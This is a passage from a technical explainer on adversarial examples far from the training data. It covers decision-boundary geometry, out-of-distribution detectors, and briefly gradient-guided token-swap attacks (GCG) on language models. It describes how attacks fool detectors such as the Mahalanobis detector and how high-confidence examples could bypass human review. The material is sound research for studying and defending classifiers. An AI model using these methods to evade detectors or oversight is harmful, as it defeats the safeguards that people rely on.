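The other logits grow only in proportion to the activations. Suppose there is one activation h, the logit for "dog" is 5h, and the added class has a logit of 0.01h². At h = 10, the logit is 50 for "dog" and 1 for the added class. The two are equal at h = 500, and beyond that the added class leads by a growing margin. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove that the added class eventually wins along almost every ray, provided that the activations keep growing. For networks in general, they prove only that the confidence in an original class can't tend to 1, so it could still settle at 99.9%.

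To test the method, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of normal test images and counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. The far images were uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. The realistic tests averaged the results for six sets of images, four of photographs and two of noise. For CIFAR-10 networks, the percentages of unfamiliar images accepted were:

| Method | Far images | Realistic tests |
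|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100 | 51.1 |
| Outlier exposure (low confidence on unrelated images) | 100 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary added class | 20 | 5.7 |
| Statistical model of the activations | 0 | 38.0 |
| PreLoad | 0 | 6.0 |

The ordinary added class had a standard error of 20 points over five runs, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce. PreLoad also accepted no far images on the other four datasets. In the realistic tests, PreLoad did about as well as the ordinary added class. Both methods trained an extra class on 300,000 unrelated images, which evidently explains their improvement over normal training in those tests, and the squared activations matter mainly at extreme distances.

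Those distances lie well outside the pixel range. In the one-activation example, there may be no valid image that reaches h = 500, and an attacker could look for static on the side where "dog" still has the highest score. Rashid and colleagues did not test PreLoad on adversarial examples and left training with them to future work.

### Keeping the logits bounded

Layer normalisation is a simpler way to stop the logits from growing without limit. It rescales the activations in a layer to a fixed average and spread for each input, so the layers that follow receive bounded values. Rashid and colleagues note that this prevents the confidence from tending to 1. Batch normalisation does not prevent this, because it rescales activations according to the training data, so the activations of a distant input can keep growing.

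In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that for infinitely wide networks that predict numbers, including at least one layer normalisation keeps the average output over random starting weights bounded at any distance from the data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets cause this average to grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, because other weights that fit the data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs.

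Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks of ordinary size to predict a structural property of small proteins, then tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for a network without it. They stress that bounded predictions needn't be correct.

A classifier can be confident even when its logits are bounded. In a ten-class model, a lead of 10 over every other logit gives the top class a probability of over 99.9%. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which bounds their logits, yet Borji's attack still found adversarial examples far from the training data for one.

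## What do these inputs show about the shape of decision boundaries?

Nie and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from the two kinds of adversarial example. An ordinary one lies just outside the region of its true class, which suggests that the region should expand to include it. A far one lies inside a class's region but looks nothing like that class, which suggests that the region should contract to exclude it. They recommend contracting the regions but don't propose a method.

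The two lessons would contradict each other only if a decision region had to grow or shrink by the same amount in every direction.

### Moving parallel to a boundary

Suppose a linear classifier with two inputs labels a point "dog" whenever the first input is positive. The point (0.5, 0) is 0.5 from the boundary. Moving it 0.6 to the left changes its label, which makes an ordinary adversarial example. Moving the original point 100 units up instead, parallel to the boundary, gives (0.5, 100). The label, score and confidence stay the same, and the point is still 0.5 from the boundary.

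Now suppose that people see a dog everywhere within 2 units of (0.5, 0) and nowhere else, so the correct region is a disc. The classifier leaves out the left side of this disc and includes everything to the right of the boundary, however distant. Its region should therefore expand on the left and contract everywhere else, which requires a curved boundary.

Even a slight curve would be enough to stop the sideways move. If the boundary is a large circle of radius R around the dog region, and its nearest point is d away, a sideways move reaches it after a distance of

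√(2Rd − d²)

If an image is d = 0.5 units from a boundary that curves toward it with radius R = 100, it can move sideways about 10 units before reaching the boundary. To move 100 units, it would need R to be about 10,000. If the boundary curves the other way, the image gets further from it as it moves sideways. The distance to the nearest point on the boundary therefore isn't enough to determine how far an image can move, because that also depends on how the boundary curves.

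### The boundary around real photographs

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured both distance and bending in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each photograph, their method works as follows:

1. Find the shortest change that takes the photograph across the boundary into any other class.
2. Find the shortest change that also crosses the boundary but is at right angles to the first.
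3. Continue in the same way, with each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
4. Choose 100 random combinations of these directions and locate the boundary along each one.

Written out, the search for the m-th change, δ_m, minimises

1/J(x + δ_m, y) + κ · ‖δ_m‖₂

The first term is small when the network is badly wrong about the true label y, and κ sets the weight on keeping the change short. The network must give the changed image a different label, the pixel values must be valid, and δ_m must be orthogonal to every earlier change. The search can miss a shorter change, so the distances it gives are upper bounds.

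If a single flat boundary lay near a photograph, only the first step would change the predicted class, because every direction at right angles to that step would run parallel to the boundary. In a ten-class problem, a region borders at most nine others, so flat boundaries would allow at most nine class-changing directions at right angles to one another. Paiton and colleagues found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, so the boundaries must bend.

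They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially on changes of size 0.5. From the accuracies they report, one can work out how many of the 100 images change label within a given L2 distance:

| L2 distance | Normal, 1st direction | Normal, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
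| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The boundary is thus nearly as close in the tenth direction as in the first, at least for the normal network. The distance kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, where the changes to the picture were still hard to see. For the adversarially trained network, the changes became noticeable at about the twentieth direction. As Paiton and colleagues added directions, the distance along the random combinations also grew smoothly, although the boundary was occasionally much further away between two of the chosen directions than along either. Results were similar for two larger networks, both WideResNet-70s.

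Paiton and colleagues say their results refute two earlier explanations of ordinary adversarial examples, one that they are isolated points and the other that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them. The case against isolation is strong and agrees with the high effective dimension that Fort and colleagues found for confident regions. The smooth growth in distance also counts against narrow spikes, but the curvature results suggest that gentler bulges are common.

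#### Which way does it bend?

At each point, a boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures, which describe how it bends in different directions. For a sphere of radius R, they all equal 1/R. Paiton and colleagues count a curvature as positive if the boundary bends around the photograph, as the circle did in the example above, and negative if it bends away. They checked their formula on spheres, where two formulas from earlier papers gave wrong answers.

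In curvature measurements for 50 of the photographs, every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. Near photographs, the normal network's average curvature tended to be negative, which means the neighbouring class's region bulges towards the photograph. The boundary was flatter in random directions than in the directions where it was closest. It was also flatter between two real photographs than between a photograph and an ordinary adversarial example.

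All this favours long sideways moves, because a boundary that is flat or bends away doesn't block them. But curvature at a point describes the boundary only near that point, so a boundary could be almost flat next to a photograph and turn sharply 5 units away.

Adversarial training moved the boundary outwards and flattened it, with the greatest flattening near photographs. The training made more difference than architecture or the network's accuracy. It also tended to bring a wider mix of other classes close to each photograph. The mix became more even for eight of the ten original classes with ResNet-50, and for six with WideResNet-70. These results show a region expanding around real images, as recommended in the first lesson, but not whether it also contracts further out.

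#### What the measurements leave out

The largest distance in the table is 2, whereas a random CIFAR-10-sized image is typically 16 or more from any photograph. The sample of 50 directions is also small, and it is deliberately unusual because the method looks for directions where the boundary is close, while a far attack needs ones where it is distant.

Some of the missing information may be in results that Paiton and colleagues discarded. They recorded a distance along the random combinations only if the boundary lay within the valid pixel range. In the worst case, this excluded about 60% of directions for the normal network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. In those directions, the label stayed the same until the image reached the edge of the input space. The edge may be close, because a photograph with one nearly black pixel can leave the valid range almost immediately. Reporting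 how far each of these images had moved would show which ones were far adversarial examples.

### Above and below the photographs

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes a decision boundary that extends beyond real images. It adopts the common view that real images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Because a network is trained only on images near this surface, it can use the directions off the surface in whatever way makes the task easiest.

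In three dimensions, the surface could be a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of cat and guacamole pictures scattered over it. The network classifies everything above its decision boundary as "cat" and everything below it as "guacamole". In Shamir and colleagues' simulation, the boundary first settled almost flat against the sheet, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. It then bent into shallow dimples, passing just below each cat cluster and just above each guacamole cluster. The researchers call these two phases clinging and dimpling.

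In this model, moving a cat picture slightly downwards produces an ordinary adversarial example. Moving it upwards would produce a far one, because its label stays the same all the way to the top of the cube. Shamir and colleagues describe the spaces on either side of the sheet as "vast half-spaces of pseudo-images". A guacamole picture that moves upwards crosses the boundary into the same half-space as the cat picture. Ordinary and far adversarial examples labelled "cat" would then lie in the same half-space and differ mainly in where they started.

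The model also allows different networks to have similar boundaries near the surface and very different ones elsewhere. That would be consistent with the finding that adversarial examples far from the training data transfer poorly between networks.

#### How good is the evidence for the model?

The clearest evidence comes from small simulations, with data on a line in two dimensions or a sheet in three, where the boundary visibly follows the data closely. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. This fits their model, but the distance was small from the start, and a short distance doesn't show that the boundary runs parallel to the surface the data lie on.

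To test the direction of adversarial changes, they estimated the surface with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. They split each ordinary adversarial change into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They also ran attacks that could move only along the surface.

| Dataset | Length of whole change ÷ length along surface | Same ratio for a random direction | Distance needed along surface ÷ distance needed without restriction |
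|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

A high ratio in the first column means the change is nearly at right angles to the surface. But almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to a surface with few dimensions, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge. The ratio was higher than chance only on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, the attack moved along the surface more than a random change would.

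The last column adds little independent support. If the network is roughly linear over short distances, an attack confined to the surface can use only the part of the gradient that lies along it. When that part is 1/5.6 of the gradient's full length, the attack must travel about 5.6 times as far as an unconfined one, which is close to the 6.2 times that Shamir and colleagues measured. The experiments therefore show that ordinary attacks mostly leave the surface, but they don't show that training turns the boundary to lie along it.

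The model also seems to conflict with Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training reduces curvature. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples. A parabolic dimple with depth h and half-width w has a curvature of 2h/w² at its bottom, so doubling its depth should double its curvature if its width stays the same. Both could be right if the dimples also become wider, by a factor of more than 1.4 when the depth doubles. Alternatively, the average curvature could mostly reflect the thousands of directions that leave the surface rather than those along it. Measuring curvature separately in the two sets of directions would distinguish between these explanations.

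The prediction about half-spaces is the most relevant here, but Shamir and colleagues did not test it far from photographs, since their CIFAR-10 attacks could move an image by at most 3 units. If "vast" refers to volume, the noise tests by Goodfellow and colleagues are evidence against the prediction for some classes, because their CIFAR-10 network confidently labelled none of the random images "truck". However, a half-space can stretch across the whole cube and still contain almost none of its volume, like the region of bright images in the earlier example. The model therefore plausibly explains how every class can have adversarial examples far from photographs, but it doesn't predict how much space they fill.

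### How long are the flat stretches?

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, a boundary between two classes is exactly flat. If the pieces are large, an image can be moved a long way alongside the boundary, as the point was in the linear example.

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, found that some pieces are large enough to contain very different images. Their attack searches for the smallest ordinary adversarial change one piece at a time. It starts at a point where the label changes on the straight line between a target photograph and a training image of another class. It then identifies the piece containing this point and finds where the decision boundary within that piece is closest to the target.

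In networks that classify German traffic signs, the first and second boundary points sometimes looked quite different and were a considerable L2 distance apart, although both lay in the same piece. Because the piece is convex and the logits are linear within it, two classes with equal logits at both points must also have equal logits everywhere on the line segment between the points.

Croce and colleagues show only a few examples, from networks with two convolutional layers, and give no average size for a piece. The first point they use is a blend of two real photographs, so the examples can't show how large the pieces are among images of static. They do show that a piece can still be wide in some direction when there are a huge number of pieces.

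The same experiments give reason for caution about all measurements of distance to a boundary. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, with changes of up to 2 in L2 distance, Croce and colleagues' attack left 3.2% of digits correctly labelled, while the best of the other attacks left 53.6%. A researcher who relied on the other attacks would have greatly overestimated the distance to the boundary.

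#### Measuring the boundary's area

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko estimate the total size of the boundary within a chosen part of the input space. They call this size the boundary's volume, though in three dimensions it would be an area. They draw 100,000 random points and use FGSM to check whether a change of at most ε gives each point a different label. The points whose labels change form a thin band around the boundary. For a small ε, the volume of this band is proportional to the boundary's size, just as the amount of paint on a wall is proportional to the wall's area.

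Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In convolutional networks, the decision boundary's area near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Between images of different classes, the area generally grew with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks followed no consistent pattern. A small boundary area near the data therefore seems to go with good performance in suitable networks, but we can infer little from this about the boundary further away.

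Burfitt and colleagues also tried to measure the boundary across the whole cube of possible images, which would have been more informative about far adversarial examples, but the results were too noisy to include. They noticed that in networks trained well past their best test loss, the gradient almost vanished at points not close to the boundary, and the computer often rounded it to zero. FGSM can't find a label change without a gradient, so they recommend a different attack at those points.

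These vanishing gradients would be expected if much of the space consisted of plateaus of high confidence, but they don't prove that the boundary is far away. The gradient of the loss vanishes whenever one logit has a large lead, even if that lead changes quickly as the input changes. If a lead of 20 shrinks by 40 per unit of distance in some direction, the boundary is only half a unit away. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack, as Croce and Hein did, would restore the gradient without moving the boundary. The measurement might then be repeatable across the whole cube.

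### Should the regions contract?

A standard classifier has to give every image a label, so the volumes of its decision regions add up to the volume of the cube. Suppose ten regions each fill a tenth of the cube, and an engineer shrinks nine of them to 1% of the cube each. The tenth then fills 91%. The classifier still mislabels static, but it now answers "frog" where it used to answer "dog" or "truck".

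Without a reject option, shrinking a class's region works only when the images removed from it belong in another class. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe star-like level sets whose arms end at pictures that look like dogs but get the label "goose". Moving those pictures from the goose region to the dog region corrects a mistake and also expands the dog region around a real photograph. Static belongs to no class, so removing it from a region correctly requires a reject option.

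For static, Nie and colleagues' proposal makes sense in two forms. The network can reject the image, for example through an added class that has the highest probability far from the data. Or it can keep all its decision regions but become less confident in most of each one. If it gave an image of static a probability of 10.1% for "dog" and slightly less for each of the other nine classes, the image would still be in the dog region but outside every region of high confidence. In this second form, the superlevel set should contract, but the decision boundary doesn't have to move.

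Either form requires a rule for where to stop. A limit on pixel distance from the training images would be a poor rule, because pixel distance does not reliably indicate what people can recognise. A region small enough to exclude all meaningless images might also exclude many ordinary photographs the network has never seen.

#### Would a smaller region be easier to leave?

Contraction might also seem to make ordinary attacks easier, since a smaller region could leave its images closer to the boundary. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues appears to support this worry. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine its assumptions. It applies to any class whose decision region fills less than half of the cube. An image from the class is either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of an image with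 a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly over the whole cube have a density of 1. If a class is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U is 10, and at least 93% of its images are within a distance of 1 of a point with another label. This holds in any number of dimensions, even though the cube's diagonal grows with the number of dimensions.

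The guarantee weakens as the images become more concentrated. For a class spread evenly over one part in 10^38 of the cube, U is 10^38, and the formula gives no guarantee for distances below about 5. A region that small could still leave a wide margin around the photographs inside it, so the theorem doesn't rule out a network that resists both kinds of attack.

Real images seem to be concentrated in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared versions of the same photographs at different resolutions and found that the share of the input space occupied by a class shrank exponentially as the number of pixels grew. So the theorem doesn't imply that real photographs must lie close to a boundary. Yet ordinary adversarial examples became easier to make at higher resolutions for every kind of network they tested. They did not establish whether this is because of how high-dimensional geometry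 interacts with the data or because of how the networks are designed.

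## Do existing defences and detectors work against them?

Nie and colleagues call far adversarial examples hard to defend against and suggest three uses for them: raising false alarms, passing as an authorised user of a face-recognition system, and hiding images. They did not test any defences or try any of these uses.

### What would an attacker gain?

The attacks need a model's gradients. For simple images such as handwritten digits, another model's gradients may be enough, but ImageNet examples rarely transfer between models, so the attacker generally needs the gradients of the model under attack. Getting them is realistic for a model that anyone can download, but not for a system that only accepts images and returns answers. If the system also returns confidence scores, an attacker could try an evolutionary search like that of Nguyen and colleagues, which needs no gradients.

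An attacker who wants a false alarm, where the model reports an object that isn't there, doesn't need to start from a real photograph, so a fooling image would work just as well. But the image has to reach the model intact. Nie et al. and Borji gave their images to the models as files, so their results don't show whether a printed pattern would still work in front of a camera.

Impersonation is less convincing. The attack starts from an image the model already accepts, so the impostor needs a photograph of the authorised user. An impostor who has that photograph and can feed images to the model could submit it unaltered. Static would help only if another part of the system rejected photographs, and a guard watching the camera feed would probably find static more suspicious than a face.

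A more basic problem with hiding an image in static is that the receiver gets back only a label, not the picture. One label out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, roughly as much as two letters of the alphabet. Anyone else with the same model can also read the label, whereas ordinary encryption would protect the whole photograph.

### Defences against small changes

Borji tested several standard defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Two transform each image before the network classifies it. One compresses the image as a JPEG, and the other randomly resizes and pads it. The attack accounted for both transformations. All figures are percentages, and far-attack success is for the largest distance tested.

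| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under an ordinary attack | Far-attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| JPEG compression | 78 | 11 | 99 |
| Random resizing and padding | 85 | 0 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 74 | 45 | 100 |

The undefended network's accuracy was perfect, presumably because Borji used photographs that the network already labelled correctly. Its accuracy on the full test set was 93.5%.

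Borji also tried blurring the images and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Smoothing lowered the far attack's success rate at small distances, but the rate recovered at larger ones. Both methods greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images, so Borji relies mainly on the comparison between the undefended and adversarially trained networks.

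Adversarial training preserved 45% of labels against an ordinary attack but did nothing to stop the far one. Borji also concludes that the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, citing a correlation of −0.02 between them. The correlation is much weaker evidence than the comparison, because the table of results has only four models, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.96 to 0.96. Including smoothing and blurring would make six, and the interval would still run from about −0.8 to 0.8.

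The far attack also succeeded almost every time, so resistance to it varied too little between models to correlate with much. On MNIST it succeeded against every model, while accuracy under ordinary attack ranged from 0% to 86%. Borji calls this the strongest possible evidence that resistance to one attack is unrelated to resistance to the other, but the far attack may equally have been too easy to reveal differences between the models.

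Attacks with the same 100% success rate can also produce images that look different. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes computed from a robust CIFAR-10 network turned images of one class into recognisable pictures of another. If an attack on such a network adds visible dog features to a dog photograph, the label "dog" may still be right after a large change. Borji did not ask people to label the images made for the adversarially trained network, so some of the network's apparent failures may be correct labels.

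### Can robustness make a model too insensitive?

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same label to every image within a distance ε of a photograph, but doesn't penalize it for keeping that label further away. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that such training can also make a model miss changes to an image that should change its label.

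Their simplest example is a digit classifier that first turns pixels with brightness below 0.5 black and the rest white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so changing their brightness by less than 0.5 usually doesn't affect which colour they become. This makes the classifier very robust to ordinary attacks. But if an attacker adds grey strokes of brightness 0.49 to turn a 1 into what a person sees as a 4, the classifier erases the strokes and still labels the image "1".

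Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different true class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖r‖ : a person assigns x + r to another class }

A 20-pixel change turned the handwritten 3 into a 5, but shifting the 3 can alter many more pixels and leave it a 3. A model that ignores all changes of up to ε pixels will therefore mislabel the 5 if ε is 20 or more, and may mislabel the shifted 3 if ε is smaller. No value of ε rules out both mistakes, because the number of changed pixels doesn't match human judgement of whether the digit has changed.

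#### The test with handwritten digits

To test this on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would make people read a digit differently. For each of 100 digits, their program rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits, picked a close match, and moved the original towards it. One version changed as few pixels as possible, 26 on average. The others could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

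Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label. The program succeeded on 55% of digits when it changed few pixels, 21% with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. Changes made by hand with a limit of 0.4 succeeded on 88%.

The table shows how often several models agreed with people's new labels on the program's successful images. All the models were about 99% accurate on unaltered digits.

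| Model | Few pixels changed (%) | Changes up to 0.3 (%) | Changes up to 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity up to 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Adversarial training, L2 up to 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
| Binary-ABS, another defended model | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The last two columns are based on only about 21 and 37 images. The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended model. In the 2019 version of the study, the undefended model agreed with people on 54% of the images with few changed pixels, and one defended model did slightly better. The undefended model agreed with people on none of the images with changes up to 0.3, so the defended models did no worse there.

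A further experiment provides better evidence because it varied only the training. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against changes of increasing size, and the networks trained against larger changes agreed less with people. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

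One model comes with a mathematical proof that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test digits, whatever changes of up to 0.4 an attacker makes. On the program's 100 images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct even after the digit has become a different one.

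Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can learn this insensitivity and still score 99% on the test set because MNIST has too little variety. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and small changes in brightness barely affect this count. A model can rely on such a feature without losing test accuracy because the test set contains no digits for which it is misleading.

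These experiments tested recognisable digits, not static. The altered digits can be far from their originals, since a change of 0.4 in every pixel has an L2 length of 11.2, about as far as Borji moved any digit. The results support the view that training against small changes can extend a region too far in directions that matter to people. The level-set experiments support the same view for photographs, because adversarially trained ResNets stayed confident across more of the area between images. Neither set of experiments shows that adversarial training makes static more likely to get a confident label.

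### Three detectors

An out-of-distribution detector works alongside the classifier and flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Borji tested three common kinds.

The first uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its top label. It flags an image if this confidence is too low.

The second uses the energy score, computed from the logits z_k:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

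The constant T is often 1. A high energy means the logits are low overall, which suggests an unfamiliar image. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the energies are −2.4 and −12.4 respectively. The energy score therefore reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

The third uses Mahalanobis distance, the measure of closeness to the training data from the transfer tests. If h is the list of activations for an image, usually from the layer just before the logits, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how the activations normally vary together, the squared distance is

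M(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The detector flags an image whose activations are far from every class average. If the activations vary independently, the formula divides each squared deviation by that activation's variance and adds up the results. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the total for an activation that normally varies by about 1, but 100 for one that normally varies by about 0.1.

Borji set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of ordinary test photographs. The table gives detection rates in per cent for ResNet-18. The genuinely unfamiliar images are photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection. Borji reports no result for the energy detector on these images.

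| Images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far adversarial examples, minimum distances 1 to 16 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| House numbers | 53 | – | 70 |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 0 | – | 98 |

The softmax detector almost inevitably fails because the attack minimises the loss, which maximises the confidence that the detector checks. The detector therefore rates a far example as more like the training data than an average photograph. The energy score fails for a similar reason, since raising the logit of the original class lowers the energy.

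The Mahalanobis detector's 100% detection rate is less reassuring than it seems. The detector already flagged every image at a minimum distance of 1, where people in Borji's pilot still recognised 88% of them, so it evidently responds to something the attack does to the activations rather than to the loss of a recognisable object. On the small vision transformer, it flagged only 1% of far examples at a distance of 1 and 50% at 16. On ImageNet with ResNet-152, it flagged nearly all far examples, while the softmax and energy detectors again flagged none.

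A different feature-based detector, which compares only the direction of an image's activations with those of training images, flagged no far examples on ResNet-18. This may be because the attack makes familiar activations unusually strong, which changes their length but not their direction. It may instead change activations that normally vary very little, and Mahalanobis distance magnifies such changes. Comparing the lengths of the activations before and after the attack would help decide between these explanations.

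When Borji's attack took the Mahalanobis detector into account, the detection rate on ResNet-18 fell from 100% to zero with no loss of attack success.

At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary photographs, even a detector that caught every attack could be impractical. If one image in 10,000 were a far example, the detector would raise about 500 false alarms for every attack it found.

### Detectors built to resist attack

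Recent work on making detectors harder to fool has concentrated on attacks that make small changes to an image. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) describe two such attacks in *HALO*, one that makes a familiar image look unfamiliar to the detector and one that makes an unfamiliar image look familiar. They train the classifier and detector together against both. Compared with the next best method, this raised the average AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones by 3.15 percentage points without attacks and 7.07 points with them.

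A far attack fits neither description because it starts from a familiar photograph and turns it into something unfamiliar, with no limit on the size of the change. It succeeds only if the detector keeps accepting the image throughout.

How well a detector resists attack also depends on which unfamiliar images it is trained with. *RODEO* (2025) trained detectors with different kinds of outliers and then attacked the detectors. On CIFAR-10, the detection score was 70.2 with generated images adapted to the dataset, but only 15.2 with Gaussian noise. Training with noise evidently isn't enough to make a detector robust in general, although these tests don't show how well it would work against noise itself.

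ROSS, the method in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), computes a detection score for each of 25 noisy copies of an image. It uses the median score and gives a bonus to familiar-looking images whose scores vary little. The idea is that scores should vary more for unfamiliar images.

Small attacks push the simpler detectors far below chance, which is an AUROC of 50%. When an attacker could change each pixel of an unfamiliar image by up to 8/255, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 4% for softmax confidence and 3% for energy. Both detectors nearly always scored the attacked images as more familiar than real photographs. Versions of ROSS did much better, at 51% to 59%, but this is only slightly above chance. On CIFAR-100, they scored 38% to 45%, which is below chance.

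Stronger noise made ROSS more robust to attack but worse on unattacked tests. With weak noise, its AUROC in the CIFAR-10 tests was 91% without an attack and 19% under the strongest attack. With the stronger noise that Stoica and colleagues chose, it was 85% and 54%.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals to detect attacked images. The first is an energy score. The second estimates how close the image is to a decision boundary by dividing the top logit's lead over its nearest competitors by how fast that lead changes. The third measures how much the model's probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. Against ten ordinary attacks on four ImageNet networks, the combination had an average AUROC of 62% to 72%, better than any of 15 other detectors. But catching 95% of the attacked images would also mean flagging 71% to 89% of unattacked ones. Gursoy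 and Mansard state that TriScore does not resist an attacker who targets it.

No published test has tried these detectors on far adversarial examples. The energy signal would probably fail on them, as it did for Borji, and a large lead for the top logit could make an image seem safely far from a boundary. The flip-and-crop signal looks more promising, because static tuned to exact pixel positions might lose its label when those positions shift. But Borji's result for random resizing suggests that the signal would stop working once an attack took it into account. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can do everything that a limited attacker can, so detectors that fail against small changes are unlikely to stop a far attack designed to evade them.

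Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Gursoy and Mansard count flagging an ordinary adversarial example as a success. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for flagging such examples, because the picture still shows a familiar object. By that paper's standard, the Mahalanobis detector is right to flag Borji's images at a distance of 16 but often wrong at a distance of 1.

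Borji's tests left out two methods aimed more directly at static: training for low confidence on noise, and adding a class for unfamiliar images.

### Is the label an error?

It is least clear whether static can count as an adversarial example. Under the broadest definition, any disagreement with an ideal human judge is an error. Tramèr and colleagues let this judge answer "garbage", which makes "dog" the wrong label for static. But by that definition, an ordinary classifier would be wrong about all static even before an attack, and their own goal for a robust model covers only images that have a class.

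Borji counts the label as correct because the image came from a photograph of that class. This choice affects calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. ResNet-18 was nearly 100% confident on far examples and Borji counted every label as right, so the model's calibration error was about zero. If any label for an unrecognisable image counted as wrong, the calibration error on those images would be nearly 100%.

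The experiments that started from noise count against the idea that the model is confident because it still detects traces of the dog that people can't see. Attackers in those experiments could often reach a chosen class with no original photograph. A direct test would be to attack one dog photograph twice, over the same large distance, once towards "dog" and once towards "truck". If the model were equally confident in both results, its confidence would depend mostly on the attacker's choice of class and very little on the photograph.

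Whether this matters depends on how the label is used. Someone sorting holiday photographs will rarely meet an image of static and loses nothing if the software calls it a dog. It matters more for a door that opens when it recognises a face, because the label triggers an action without anyone looking at the image. The same is true of a car that should slow down when its camera shows something unfamiliar, such as the fog in an example by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. Systems that send only low-confidence images to a human reviewer are also exposed, because a far adversarial example gets a high-confidence label and so would never reach the reviewer, who would be likely to notice that it shows nothing.

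## Do the same failures occur with text and sound?

Attacks on images adjust pixel values a little at a time, but text can't be changed in such small steps. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss J with respect to those numbers. But a small step from one embedding usually leads to a list of numbers that doesn't match any token. The attacker therefore has to swap whole tokens, using the gradient only as a guide to which swaps to try.

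If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the predicted change in the loss is

(e′ − e) · ∇ₑJ

With e = (1, 0), e′ = (0.8, 0.5) and a gradient of (0.2, −0.4), the predicted change in loss is −0.04 − 0.20 = −0.24. A swap moves the embedding a long way, so this prediction can be badly wrong, as it can be for a single large step on an image. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common search method, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It then tries a random sample of them and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

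Text has no equivalent of pixel distance either. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. For text, "far from the training data" mostly has to mean that people can no longer understand the input.

### Removing words until almost nothing is left

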